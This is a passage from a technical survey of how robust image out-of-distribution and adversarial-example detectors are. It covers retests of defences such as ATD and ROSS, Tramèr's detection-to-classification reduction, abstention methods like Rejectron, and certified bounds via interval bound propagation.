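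### A retest with a larger budget

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues retested these defences in 2022 and found two common faults in the original evaluations. Some allowed only very small perturbations, as ALOE's main tests did, and others attacked the classifier instead of the detector.

The second fault affected OSAD, a defence that combines adversarial training with layers that remove noise from the network's features. OSAD's detection AUROC was 0.813 when PGD altered ordinary pictures to change the classifier's answer, but only 0.544 when PGD targeted the detection score. The attack on the score did little harm to classification accuracy, which was 77.7%, compared with 41.9% under the attack on the classifier. Because each attack mostly damaged its own target, we can infer little about robustness to one from a test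 against the other.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues then attacked each detector's own score using PGD at 8/255. The results below are AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, averaged over eight sets of outliers. The OpenMax score adjusts the classifier's output using a statistical model of its logits. HAT is a variant of adversarial training that loses less clean accuracy.

| Detector | No attack | Ordinary pictures attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
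|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pretrained network, confidence | 0.975 | 0.448 | 0.172 | 0.002 |
| Large pretrained network, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 0.827 | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
| ALOE, confidence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 0.821 | 0.613 | 0.648 | 0.415 |
| ATD (their own defence) | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

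The large pretrained network had the best results without an attack and the worst with one. Attackers can easily give an outlier high confidence, but it is harder for them to move its activations close to a class average, so the Mahalanobis score is better than the confidence score at catching disguised outliers. It is worse at recognizing ordinary pictures that have been attacked, because almost any unusual change to them increases their Mahalanobis distance.

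ATOM's result is the strongest evidence against training on perturbed outliers. ATOM was built to resist attacks that alter only the outliers, but under such an attack its AUROC was 0.447, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its AUROC fell to 0.156 when the attacker altered ordinary pictures, which is unsurprising because it isn't presented as resistant to those attacks.

The last column, in which both ordinary pictures and outliers are attacked, describes a harsher situation than most defenders face. Suppose an ordinary picture has a confidence of 0.9 and an outlier has 0.6, and an attack can move either by 0.2. Lowering the ordinary picture to 0.7 or raising the outlier to 0.8 keeps them in the right order, but doing both reverses it. An attacker trying to sneak an outlier past a detector normally can't alter other people's ordinary pictures. The column for attacked outliers is therefore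 a better measure of resistance to evasion, and none of the earlier defences in the table scores above 0.65 there.

ATD uses a fixed HAT network to extract features and trains a small second network, the discriminator, to tell ordinary features from outlying ones. A generator produces artificial outlier features meant to fool the discriminator. Real outliers, photographs of food, help stabilise training. During training, PGD attacks the ordinary pictures and the real outliers but not the generated features. Attacking the generated features as well made a version of ATD slightly worse.

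Most of ATD's robustness seems to come from the HAT features. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced them with features from a standard network, the AUROC with both groups attacked fell from 0.693 to 0.029. Keeping the HAT features but training the discriminator without attacks gave 0.511. Robust classifiers also accounted for most of the robustness in the earlier experiments on rejection.

The test of ATD was stricter than that of its rivals, with 100 steps of PGD instead of 10. But ATD's designers ran the test themselves, with only one random start, so 0.862 is not a reliable lower bound. The rivals' results are safer to rely on, because a longer attack could only have made them worse.

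### Should OOD detectors have to resist adaptive attacks?

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors that engineers can add to an existing classifier. They attacked only the classifier and checked whether the detectors flagged the altered pictures as outliers. They judged all 16 inadequate, though two based on the Mahalanobis distance had some success.

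One of those two shows how much a detector's performance depends on the attack. On ImageNet pictures with a standard network, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.9995 against PGD but 0.49 against DeepFool, an older attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Plain confidence had an AUROC of 0.04 against PGD and 0.61 against DeepFool. Neither attack took the detectors into account.

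Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing:

1. Use strong attacks, with settings that don't weaken them.
2. Test on larger models and more realistic pictures, such as ImageNet.
3. Build in a countermeasure to the attack.
4. Try adaptive attacks, including disguised outliers.

They want every new OOD detector to go through at least the first level. They include the fourth for completeness from a security point of view, but do not believe it is "the ultimate goal for OOD detectors".

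Part of the disagreement is about whether a detector should reject an ordinary picture that has been attacked. Lorenz and colleagues count rejection as a success. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* takes the view that a slightly altered horse is still a horse, so the detector should accept it. In its tests at 1/255, no detector rejected more than 13% of CIFAR-10 pictures that PGD had altered to fool the classifier, and the paper treats these low rejection rates as correct behaviour.

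Whether it makes sense to accept or reject attacked pictures depends on the classifier. At a perturbation size of 1/255, the standard CIFAR-10 network classified 25% of them correctly, so accepting them all would let through mostly wrong answers. The ALOE network classified 84% correctly, so rejecting them all would discard mostly correct answers.

Arguably, not every OOD detector needs to resist adaptive attacks. Many guard against accidents, such as unfamiliar weather in camera images, and robust detectors can perform worse on clean images, where ATD's AUROC was 0.943 while the large pretrained network reached 0.995 with the Mahalanobis distance. A hospital that controls its own scanners might reasonably prefer the pretrained network.

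The case is much weaker when strangers supply the inputs. Sehwag and colleagues printed altered signs that a traffic-sign system classified as the real signs they had chosen, succeeding 95.2% of the time with one type. They also altered 30 harmless pictures so that a commercial content-moderation service labelled them as explicit, gory, suggestive or drug-related. They had no access to the service's internals and needed about 3,000 queries on average. These systems didn't have the OOD detectors discussed here, but the attacks show that people can exploit outliers outside the laboratory.

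The first level of testing can't support a claim of security in such settings. A Mahalanobis detector would have passed it with a nearly perfect score against PGD, yet in the first section's experiment, an attack with a small penalty on the distance reduced detection to zero. The fourth level matters most when designers claim protection against tampering, but they can reasonably leave it out if they claim only to handle natural outliers.

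### Two later defences

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, use no outliers in training and report much better results than ATD. Their detector measures how far an input's features lie from those of nearby training pictures. Adversarial training tends to produce a network whose loss changes sharply when its weights change a little, which makes training unstable. To counter this, they move the weights to a nearby point where the loss is higher, compute the gradient there, and use it to update the original weights.

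On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over clean images and five attacks was 0.948, compared with 0.874 for ATD. The attacks came from a standard software toolbox, and the description of the tests does not indicate that the attacks followed the gradient of the detector's distance score.

The results also suggest that the attacks were poorly targeted, since a competent attack should never improve detection. On CIFAR-100, the detector performed slightly better under four of the five attacks than on clean images. PGD, for instance, raised its AUROC from 0.873 to 0.881.

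ATOM's AUROC under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 0.726 in this test, but 0.067 when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked its score directly. The two teams used different sets of outliers, and their versions of ATOM gave different results even on clean pictures, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The new detector's 0.948 is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against an attack on its own score.

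Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, take a different approach, called ROSS, which needs no retraining. ROSS makes 25 noisy copies of an input and computes an existing score, such as confidence, for each. It then takes the median score, m, and the typical distance of the scores from that median, s. The final score is

min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) × (1 + λ/s),

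where t is a cut-off that 95% of ordinary inputs exceed and λ is 0.05. A high score means a familiar input. If t is 0.7 and m is 0.9, a stable input with s = 0.01 scores 0.7 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.9. An unstable one with s = 0.1 scores 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.0. An input whose median is below the cut-off gets no bonus for stability, because some outliers get low scores very consistently.

ROSS is meant to fix a weakness in detectors that perturb the input in one direction before scoring it. One such detector, PRO, searches for a small change that lowers the score. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC of one base score from 0.26 to 0.56 when attackers lowered the scores of ordinary pictures, but only from 0.04 to 0.11 when they raised the scores of outliers. Random noise favours neither direction. The results for ROSS with confidence as the base score are much more even:

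| Budget | Ordinary pictures attacked: confidence | Ordinary pictures attacked: ROSS | Outliers attacked: confidence | Outliers attacked: ROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.684 | 0.777 | 0.578 | 0.777 |
| 4/255 | 0.487 | 0.697 | 0.251 | 0.700 |
| 8/255 | 0.279 | 0.523 | 0.038 | 0.527 |

These attacks used only gradients of the base score and left out the noise, the median and the stability bonus. They therefore tested ROSS against an attacker who knows its base score but not how ROSS processes that score. Even so, ROSS was close to guessing at 8/255. Across the four base scores that Stoica and colleagues tried, its AUROC was 0.51 to 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.38 to 0.45 on CIFAR-100.

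Stoica and colleagues attacked the whole smoothed score in one setting, with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10. They used EOT, which averages gradients over random draws. This attack was weaker than the one on the base score, leaving the AUROC about three points higher. They attribute this to the noise in ROSS being mild enough for the base score's gradient to point the right way, and to EOT's estimates varying a lot from draw to draw.

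That may be true, but doing worse than a simpler attack is also a standard sign that an adaptive attack is poor. Dividing by s could produce badly scaled gradients, for example. An attacker could drop that term and raise the average base score over many noisy copies, which should also raise the median. Until someone tries this, the figures for 2/255 and 4/255 are best read as upper limits.

The noise also makes detection worse when nobody is attacking. With another base score on CIFAR-10, raising the noise level from 0.025 to 0.1 increased the AUROC for outliers attacked at 8/255 from 0.19 to 0.54, but reduced the AUROC on clean pictures from 0.91 to 0.85.

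### Signals that fail independently

Some designers combine signals that fail on different inputs, hoping to make the detector more robust. CORE (2026) adds a second signal to confidence and argues that the two fail independently. Independence is a good reason to combine them when outliers arise by accident. If each signal misses 10% of outliers and the misses are independent, both miss only 1% of them.

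The 1% is how often both signals miss an outlier that was chosen without regard to either. An attacker instead starts with one outlier, can choose among a vast number of altered versions within the budget, and needs only one that gets past both signals.

Independence between the two signals may even help the attacker. Suppose they respond to unrelated features of a picture, so that their gradients are at right angles. A small step halfway between the two directions moves both scores in the attacker's favor, each by 71% as much as a step of the same size aimed at that score alone. The attacker has trouble only when the gradients point in nearly opposite directions, so that fooling one signal makes the attack easier for the other to detect. Independent failures on natural outliers are not evidence that the gradients oppose each other in this way.

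Warren He and colleagues broke a three-detector combination in 2017 even though its two neural networks often failed on different attacks. Combining signals can still make attacks harder, as it apparently did for the batch test USAD. But the evidence for USAD came from attacking its parts together, and counting separate mistakes on unattacked pictures can't replace that test.

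## Theory: how hard detection is compared with classification

Tramèr proved that detection is closer in difficulty to classification than many designers of detectors expect. They expect detection to be easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, while a classifier has to work out what an attacked picture originally showed. But any detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier, with no reject option, that is robust to changes of size ε/2. This takes no extra training data, though the new classifier may need an enormous amount of computation for each input.

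### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

"Detector" here means the whole system, which either labels an input or rejects it. The new classifier handles a possibly altered input x̂ in three steps:

1. Run the system on x̂. If the system accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If the system rejects x̂, search the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that input.
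3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the system is robust at an ordinary picture x, so it labels x correctly and never accepts a wrong label within ε of it. An attacker then moves x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. Step 1 can't return a wrong label, because x̂ is within ε of x. Step 2 always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other input x' first, but by the triangle inequality

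d(x, x') ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x') ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so any label that the system gives x' is also correct. The new classifier is therefore right wherever the system was robust, and its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least the system's robust accuracy with detection at ε.

For example, suppose inputs are single numbers, with ordinary cats at 0 and ordinary dogs at 10. The system accepts anything within 1 of either and rejects the rest, so it is robust to changes of up to 8. If an attacker moves a cat to 4, the system rejects it. The new classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted inputs only between 0 and 1, and labels the input a cat.

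The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips can't turn one valid message into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. In Tramèr's construction, the ordinary picture corresponds to the valid message and the attack corresponds to the flipped bits.

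The search in step 2 takes the most computation. For a neural network, no known efficient method is guaranteed to find an accepted input whenever one exists. In practice the search may often be easier, because any accepted input will do and the gradient attacks in earlier sections often find one quickly.

### From a robust classifier to a robust detector

Conversely, given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a defender can build a system that is robust with detection at ε. The system rejects x̂ if any input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. This is Chen and colleagues' stability check with a radius of ε/2 and a search that always finds such an input if one exists. As with that check, an attacker who can change an input by up to ε can succeed only if the classifier mislabels some input within ε/2 of the original.

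This direction lowers clean accuracy, because the system also rejects any unaltered picture whose predicted label changes within ε/2. Its clean accuracy therefore only equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison had a robust accuracy of about 79% at 4/255, so the system built from it would get only about 79% of unaltered pictures right. This helps explain why Chen and colleagues chose a much smaller radius, about 1.4/255.

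Chen and colleagues also showed that the twofold gain shrinks when rejecting a slightly changed picture counts as an error. Suppose rejection counts as an error for changes of up to αε, and the system rejects every input within δε of the decision boundary. For two classes, the system's error is then at most the classifier's error at the larger of (α + δ)ε and (1 − δ)ε. The best choice of δ makes the two equal, at (1 + α)ε/2. With α = 0 this is Tramèr's ε/2. With α = 0.25 it is 0.625ε, so the gain in distance falls from 2 to 1.6, and with α = 1 there is no gain. They proved that for some data no system can beat this bound.

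### A plausibility check for published results

Tramèr used the reduction mainly to check whether detection results are believable. A claim of 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best known had 79%. Researchers would have examined a claim to have built such a classifier very closely, though the equivalent detection claim may sound reasonable.

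Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, Tramèr subtracted all the possible errors from 100% to get a minimum robust accuracy. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a clean error of 5%, missed up to 19% of adaptive attacks at an L2 distance of 4, and rejected up to 20% of ordinary pictures. Its robust accuracy with detection would be at least 100 − (5 + 19 + 20) = 56%, which implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a distance of 2. The best classifier known at the time had 10%. Another detector, by Miller and colleagues, had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, where the best classifier had 30%.

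Raghuram and colleagues also reported good results on MNIST at an L2 distance of 8.9. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often substitute an ordinary digit of the wrong class. No detector could reject the substitute without also rejecting ordinary digits.

The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The table shows eight of the 14, all of which appeared in earlier sections.

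| Detector | Data set and budget | Implied accuracy with detection, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| One detector per class | CIFAR-10, L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Generative classifier | CIFAR-10, L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| The Odds are Odd | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
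| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Two opposed checks | ImageNet, L∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

The classifiers in the last column date from 2019 to 2021, and better ones since then may have changed the closest verdicts. An improvement of 2 points would change the verdict for the two opposed checks, 4 for Grosse and colleagues' detector, and 7 for Feinman and colleagues'. Changing it for Hendrycks and Gimpel's, Miller's or Raghuram's detector would take about 45 points or more. A changed verdict would not show that the three closest detectors are robust, because direct attacks have already evaded all of them.

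Most of the 14 papers used only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case, so the 12 failures are better evidence of weak testing than of explicit claims to a breakthrough. Passing the check is not good evidence of robustness. *The Odds are Odd* passed, but logit matching later reduced its detection rate to zero. The check also can't be applied to papers that report only an AUROC.

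The check also works on newer detectors. Yun and colleagues' layer-inconsistency detector caught 99.3% of ordinary PGD attacks at 8/255 with 5% false positives. If the classifier was about 95% accurate on clean pictures, as is standard for CIFAR-10, then subtracting the false positives (5%), missed attacks (0.7%) and classifier errors (5%) leaves an accuracy with detection of about 89%. A classifier with 89% accuracy at 4/255 would beat Tramèr's comparison figure by 10 points, which suggests that ordinary PGD was much weaker than the worst-case attack. Yun and colleagues' adaptive attacks confirmed this.

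### What the reduction leaves possible

The reduction leaves open the possibility of robust detectors. If robust classifiers exist, so do robust detectors, and a breakthrough in either would lead to one in the other, setting aside the computation required. Certified results, which come with proofs, fit this pattern closely.

A twofold gain in distance can also be valuable. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites 66.6% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. If a detector could fully convert the 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 into robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, rejection would add about 12 points. The gain can be larger where robust classification is impossible. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every MNIST picture grey, so no classifier can recover the digit, but a detector can reject grey pictures.

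The plausibility check is weaker if extra computation can make a classifier more robust, because a practical detector might then imply only a slow classifier that would surprise nobody. Tramèr thinks robustness is more likely to be limited by data. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so the difficulty is in matching that on new ones. For one artificial task, researchers have proved that robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification, however much computation is available. For other artificial tasks, the obstacle to learning a robust classifier is purely computational, so the reduction doesn't show that detection is also hard.

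Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, proved that computation after the input arrives can help a defender. Under cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a task in which every correct answer can itself be posed as a harder question. An attacker can keep feeding a fixed model its own answers until it fails, but a defender who does new computation for each question can continue the calculation past the point reached in the attacker's question.

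Their proof covers an artificial task with many correct answers to each question, and they left open whether anything similar holds for classification. They also cite Croce and colleagues, who in 2022 tested defences that do extra computation on each input and found that none improved on fixed defences and all were slower. For image classifiers, these results favour Tramèr's view that computation is not the main obstacle.

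The proof also requires a measure of change that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual norms do, but the size of an adversarial patch, a block of pixels that an attacker can replace, does not. Two small patches in opposite corners of an image produce a change that no single patch of twice the size could make. Tramèr left open whether a similar result holds for patches.

### Is an approximate confidence score easier to learn?

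Pang and colleagues responded to Tramèr's result by estimating how hard it is to learn their multiplier, which turns confidence into rectified confidence. A network could get within 0.05 of the ideal value by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into 20 equal intervals and predicting the correct one. Learning the multiplier is then like a classification task with 20 classes.

They compare this with CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100. A network that reaches 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 might reach 70% on CIFAR-100, so they expect the multiplier to be accurate enough on 70% to 90% of test pictures.

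That estimate is for pictures that nobody has altered to fool the multiplier. Pang and colleagues concede most of Tramèr's point. They say that making the multiplier accurate for every change within the budget would amount to training a certified classifier, and that the success rates of certified defences indicate how often this would work.

The number of classes is also a poor guide to how hard the task is. To predict the right interval for an attacked picture, the multiplier has to estimate how much probability the classifier assigns to the true class, which is hard to do without recognising that class. Tramèr's reduction still applies when the detector relies on approximation, because the proof uses only the fact that a detector accepts some inputs and rejects others, as any score with a threshold does.

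An approximate score could still provide some of the twofold gain, or work for many pictures but not all. So far there is little evidence that rectified confidence does either, since it did not beat plain confidence in Chen and colleagues' test.

### Abstaining when the attacker can submit anything

Rejection matters much more when attackers aren't limited to small changes. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the attacker replace test inputs with anything at all. A system that has fixed its rejection rule in advance can't guarantee few errors in this setting, because an attacker who finds one accepted mistake can submit it over and over. Their algorithm, Rejectron, therefore looks at a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to reject:

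1. Train a classifier h on labelled examples.
2. Search the same family of classifiers for one that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such classifier remains.

The proof assumes that the family contains the true labelling rule. If h still made many mistakes on the accepted inputs, the true rule would agree with h on the training examples and disagree with it on the inputs h got wrong. The search could have chosen the true rule, so the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it will rarely reject new inputs of the same kind.

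With n training examples and n test inputs, the guarantee limits two rates: wrong answers as a share of the batch, and the share of ordinary inputs that Rejectron would reject. With high probability, each is at most about

√((2d/n) · log₂(2n)).

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way. If n is 50,000 and d is 15, the limit is 10%. But linear rules on the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture have a VC dimension of 3,073, which puts the limit above 100%, so the guarantee provides no useful bound for them. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better in general.

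The guarantee also assumes that the correct labels don't change between training and testing. If even the best classifier in the family misclassifies a share η of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below √η, ignoring a constant factor. For example, if η is 1%, √η is 10%.

Rejectron also has no fixed limit on how much of the batch it rejects. If an attacker replaces 60% of the inputs, the algorithm may reject all of those and a few ordinary ones. A follow-up, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), notes that its algorithms are not robust to small perturbations, though they may at least abstain on perturbed inputs.

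Palumbo and colleagues attacked an unsupervised version of Rejectron built with neural networks. It kept a robust accuracy of 72.1% on MNIST but only 14.5% on CIFAR-10, where the best setting rejected no inputs. These results are consistent with the theorem because its guarantee is meaningless for such flexible networks.

They also combined unlabelled test inputs with Tramèr's way of turning a classifier into a detector. In theory, the number of training examples this method needs grows in proportion to the VC dimension, whereas the number required by the known guarantee for rejection alone grows exponentially with it. However, the method may fail to find any classifier that meets its conditions.

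The practical version had a robust accuracy of 73.9% on CIFAR-10 against its designers' adaptive attack, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Most of the gain came from rejection, since accuracy fell only to 72.5% without training on the test inputs but to 51.6% without rejection.

Palumbo and colleagues were somewhat reassured that 73.9% is below Tramèr's limit of 79%, but that limit came from a much stronger classifier. Their own small network had a robust accuracy of only 44.8% at 8/255 after ordinary adversarial training, so its accuracy at 4/255 would be a better comparison. Their measure is also more lenient than Tramèr's because it checks only the version of each picture that the attacker submits.

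### Abstaining when the attacker can't choose the direction

In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who can move a picture's internal features any distance, but only along a randomly chosen direction. They proved that if a classifier can't abstain, it will mislabel a picture from at least one class with a probability of nearly one half when the attacker moves the picture far enough. This is because the classes fill the whole feature space, so at least one of them occupies no more than half of any very large region.

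A classifier that can abstain does much better with a simple rule. It copies the label of the nearest training example if that example is close enough, and otherwise answers "don't know". An attacker then has to move the input close to a training example of another class. If the classes are well separated in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction almost never leads to such a point.

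In tests on CIFAR-10 with 512 feature dimensions, this attacker always beat an ordinary linear classifier. Results for the nearest-neighbour rule depended on the distance limit and on how the network had learned its features. These four results are for versions that also discarded training examples too close to another class.

| How the network learned its features | Distance limit | Wrong answers under attack | Ordinary pictures rejected |
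|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 2 | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| With labels | 3 | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| Without labels | 2 | 3.1% | 49.9% |
| Without labels | 3 | 1.2% | 33.4% |

The low error rates depend on the direction being random. Balcan and colleagues' attacker can't use feature matching, which moves directly towards another class, so their result doesn't show that the nearest-neighbour rule would withstand PGD.

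Balcan and colleagues' result is also compatible with Tramèr's, because in their setting the classifier isn't given the attacker's direction. If it were, it could search back along that direction for an accepted input, as in Tramèr's construction, and would need no reject option.

Some loss of performance on unaltered inputs may be unavoidable. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proved that, for tasks with two classes, abstaining can improve robustness only by worsening performance on unaltered inputs, however the designer chooses when to abstain.

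### Disguised outliers

Tramèr's reduction does not directly cover OOD inputs, because the proof starts with an ordinary picture and recovers its correct label, which an outlier does not have. The reduction also does not establish how hard it is to detect unaltered outliers.

A detector that must accept slightly altered ordinary pictures and reject slightly altered outliers is a robust classifier with two classes, "ordinary" and "outlier". It has no third option that could make the task easier.

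A detector that has to resist only disguised outliers has an easier task, but a defender can use the same search to turn it into one that resists changes half as large to both outliers and ordinary pictures. Suppose the first detector accepts unaltered ordinary pictures and rejects every outlier that an attacker has changed by up to ε. The second detector accepts an input if the first accepts anything within ε/2 of it. If an attacker changes an ordinary picture by up to ε/2, the search can reach the original, so the second detector accepts the altered picture. If an attacker changes an outlier by up to ε/2, everything the search can reach is within ε of the original outlier, so the first detector rejects all of it and the second rejects the altered outlier.

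Given enough computation, a detector that resists disguised outliers at ε can therefore be turned into one that resists both kinds of attack at ε/2. The argument carries over to AUROC if the second detector uses the lowest suspicion score that the first gives to any input within ε/2. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' ATD had an AUROC of 0.862 against disguised outliers at 8/255. If that is close to the worst case, there is a slower detector with an AUROC of at least 0.862 when attackers alter both groups at 4/255. ALOE scored 0.755 in its designers' test of that kind, which used different outliers. The implied improvement is large but not wildly implausible.

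## Mathematical guarantees for detectors

When an attack on a detector fails, a better attack might still succeed. A certified bound is a proof that no input within the budget can push a score past a given value, so it also holds against later attacks within that budget. Most of the certified detectors described here protect against disguised outliers.

### Confidence far from the training data

Most image classifiers are ReLU networks, in which each unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and in each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, as a result, confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction away from the data.

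An input that moves outward in a fixed direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, the gaps between logits grow in proportion to the distance. Suppose a two-class network has logits of 2α and α at distance α. Its confidence is 0.73 at a distance of 1, 0.993 at 5 and 0.99995 at 10. The proof requires only that no two logits have the same slope, which is almost always true of a normally trained network. Dividing the logits by a constant, as ODIN does, delays the rise in confidence but doesn't prevent it.

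The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. But it shows that low confidence on unfamiliar inputs has to be built into a network.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, built it in with two density estimates. One, a(x), measures how typical an input is of the ordinary pictures, and the other, b(x), how typical it is of a large collection of outliers. With K classes, the probability of class y becomes

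p(y|x) = (p_in(y|x) · a(x) + b(x)/K) / (a(x) + b(x)),

where p_in is the ordinary classifier's probability. Each density is a sum of bell-shaped Gaussian curves. Meinke and Hein kept the outlier curves at least twice as wide as the widest ordinary one, so a(x) shrinks faster than b(x) far from the data and every class probability approaches 1/K.

The formula also limits confidence throughout a ball around an input. The worst case combines the largest a(x) in the ball with the smallest b(x). With ten classes, confidence can't exceed 11% anywhere in the ball if the largest a(x) is at most about 1.1% of the smallest b(x).

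Meinke and Hein found balls with this guarantee around 200 images of random noise, then attacked several detectors with images from inside those balls. On CIFAR-10, the attack made four detectors (plain confidence, ODIN, a Mahalanobis detector and outlier exposure) rate every noise image as more familiar than the median ordinary picture. The attack could not do this to the new method, which had a classification error of 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for a standard network.

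This test favoured the new method, because noise is an easy outlier and the balls were chosen so that the method could certify them. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) found in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* that the method gave no useful guarantee under the L∞ norm, even around noise. An attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced the method's AUROC on CIFAR-100 outliers from 0.930 to 0.233.

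### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation gives much better L∞ guarantees. It replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then computes the range of every unit's output, layer by layer.

For example, suppose a unit has weights (2, −1) and input (1, 1), and the attacker can change each input coordinate by up to 0.1, so both lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The lowest possible output is 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7, and the highest is 2 × 1.1 − 0.9 = 1.3. ReLU leaves this range unchanged because it is entirely positive, but would cut a range of −0.3 to 0.5 down to 0 to 0.5. The next layer takes the resulting ranges as its inputs.

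For a whole layer with weights W and offsets c, the new upper and lower limits are

upper = ReLU(W⁺ · old upper + W⁻ · old lower + c)

lower = ReLU(W⁺ · old lower + W⁻ · old upper + c),

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones.

The true output always lies within these limits, but the limits can be much too wide because the method ignores how units vary together. Suppose the next layer subtracts the unit above from an identical copy. The result is always 0, but the method gives a range of −0.6 to 0.6. This excess builds up from layer to layer, so the limits are usually useless for a deep network trained in the normal way. Designers therefore train networks to keep the limits narrow.

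Limits on the logits also put a cap on confidence. The confidence of class k is

1 / (exp(z_1 − z_k) + … + exp(z_K − z_k)),

so it can be high only if z_k is well above the other logits. Suppose that, for every allowed change to an outlier, none of ten logits can exceed another by more than 1. Confidence is then at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or 0.232. A detector with a threshold above 0.232 will reject every altered version of that outlier within the budget.

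### Training a classifier with guaranteed low confidence

Bitterwolf and colleagues used this cap in a training method called GOOD. The network learns to classify ordinary pictures as usual, while a second loss reduces the largest possible gap between logits around each training outlier. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the confidence of a CIFAR-10 network trained this way was guaranteed to stay below 22.7% under any change of up to 0.01 per colour value. An attack within the same limit made a network trained with outlier exposure overconfident.

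To get a certified AUROC, they compared the cap on confidence for each outlier with the actual confidence on each ordinary picture. The true worst-case AUROC must lie between this figure and the AUROC under their best attack. The table shows results for the version that applies the cap to all training outliers.

| Ordinary pictures | Outliers | Budget | Classifier accuracy | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Certified AUROC |
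|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| MNIST digits | Clothing | 0.3 | 98.7% | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
| MNIST digits | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 98.7% | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

The house-number result is strong enough to be useful in practice. If the detector rejects 5% of ordinary pictures, every outlier it accepts must rank above at least that 5%. An AUROC of 0.981 leaves 1.9% of pairs in the wrong order, so the detector can accept at most 0.019/0.05, or 38%, of the outliers and is guaranteed to reject at least 62%, whatever the attacker does within a budget of almost 8/255.

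The guarantees are weaker when the outliers resemble the ordinary pictures. For handwritten letters, the true worst case could lie anywhere between 0.033 and 0.538. On CIFAR-10, that range is tiny, but even the clean AUROC is poor. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the low AUROC to training outliers that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes, which made the network less confident on ordinary pictures too. Applying the cap to only the easiest 80% of training outliers raised the clean AUROC to 0.856 but lowered the certified one to 0.423.

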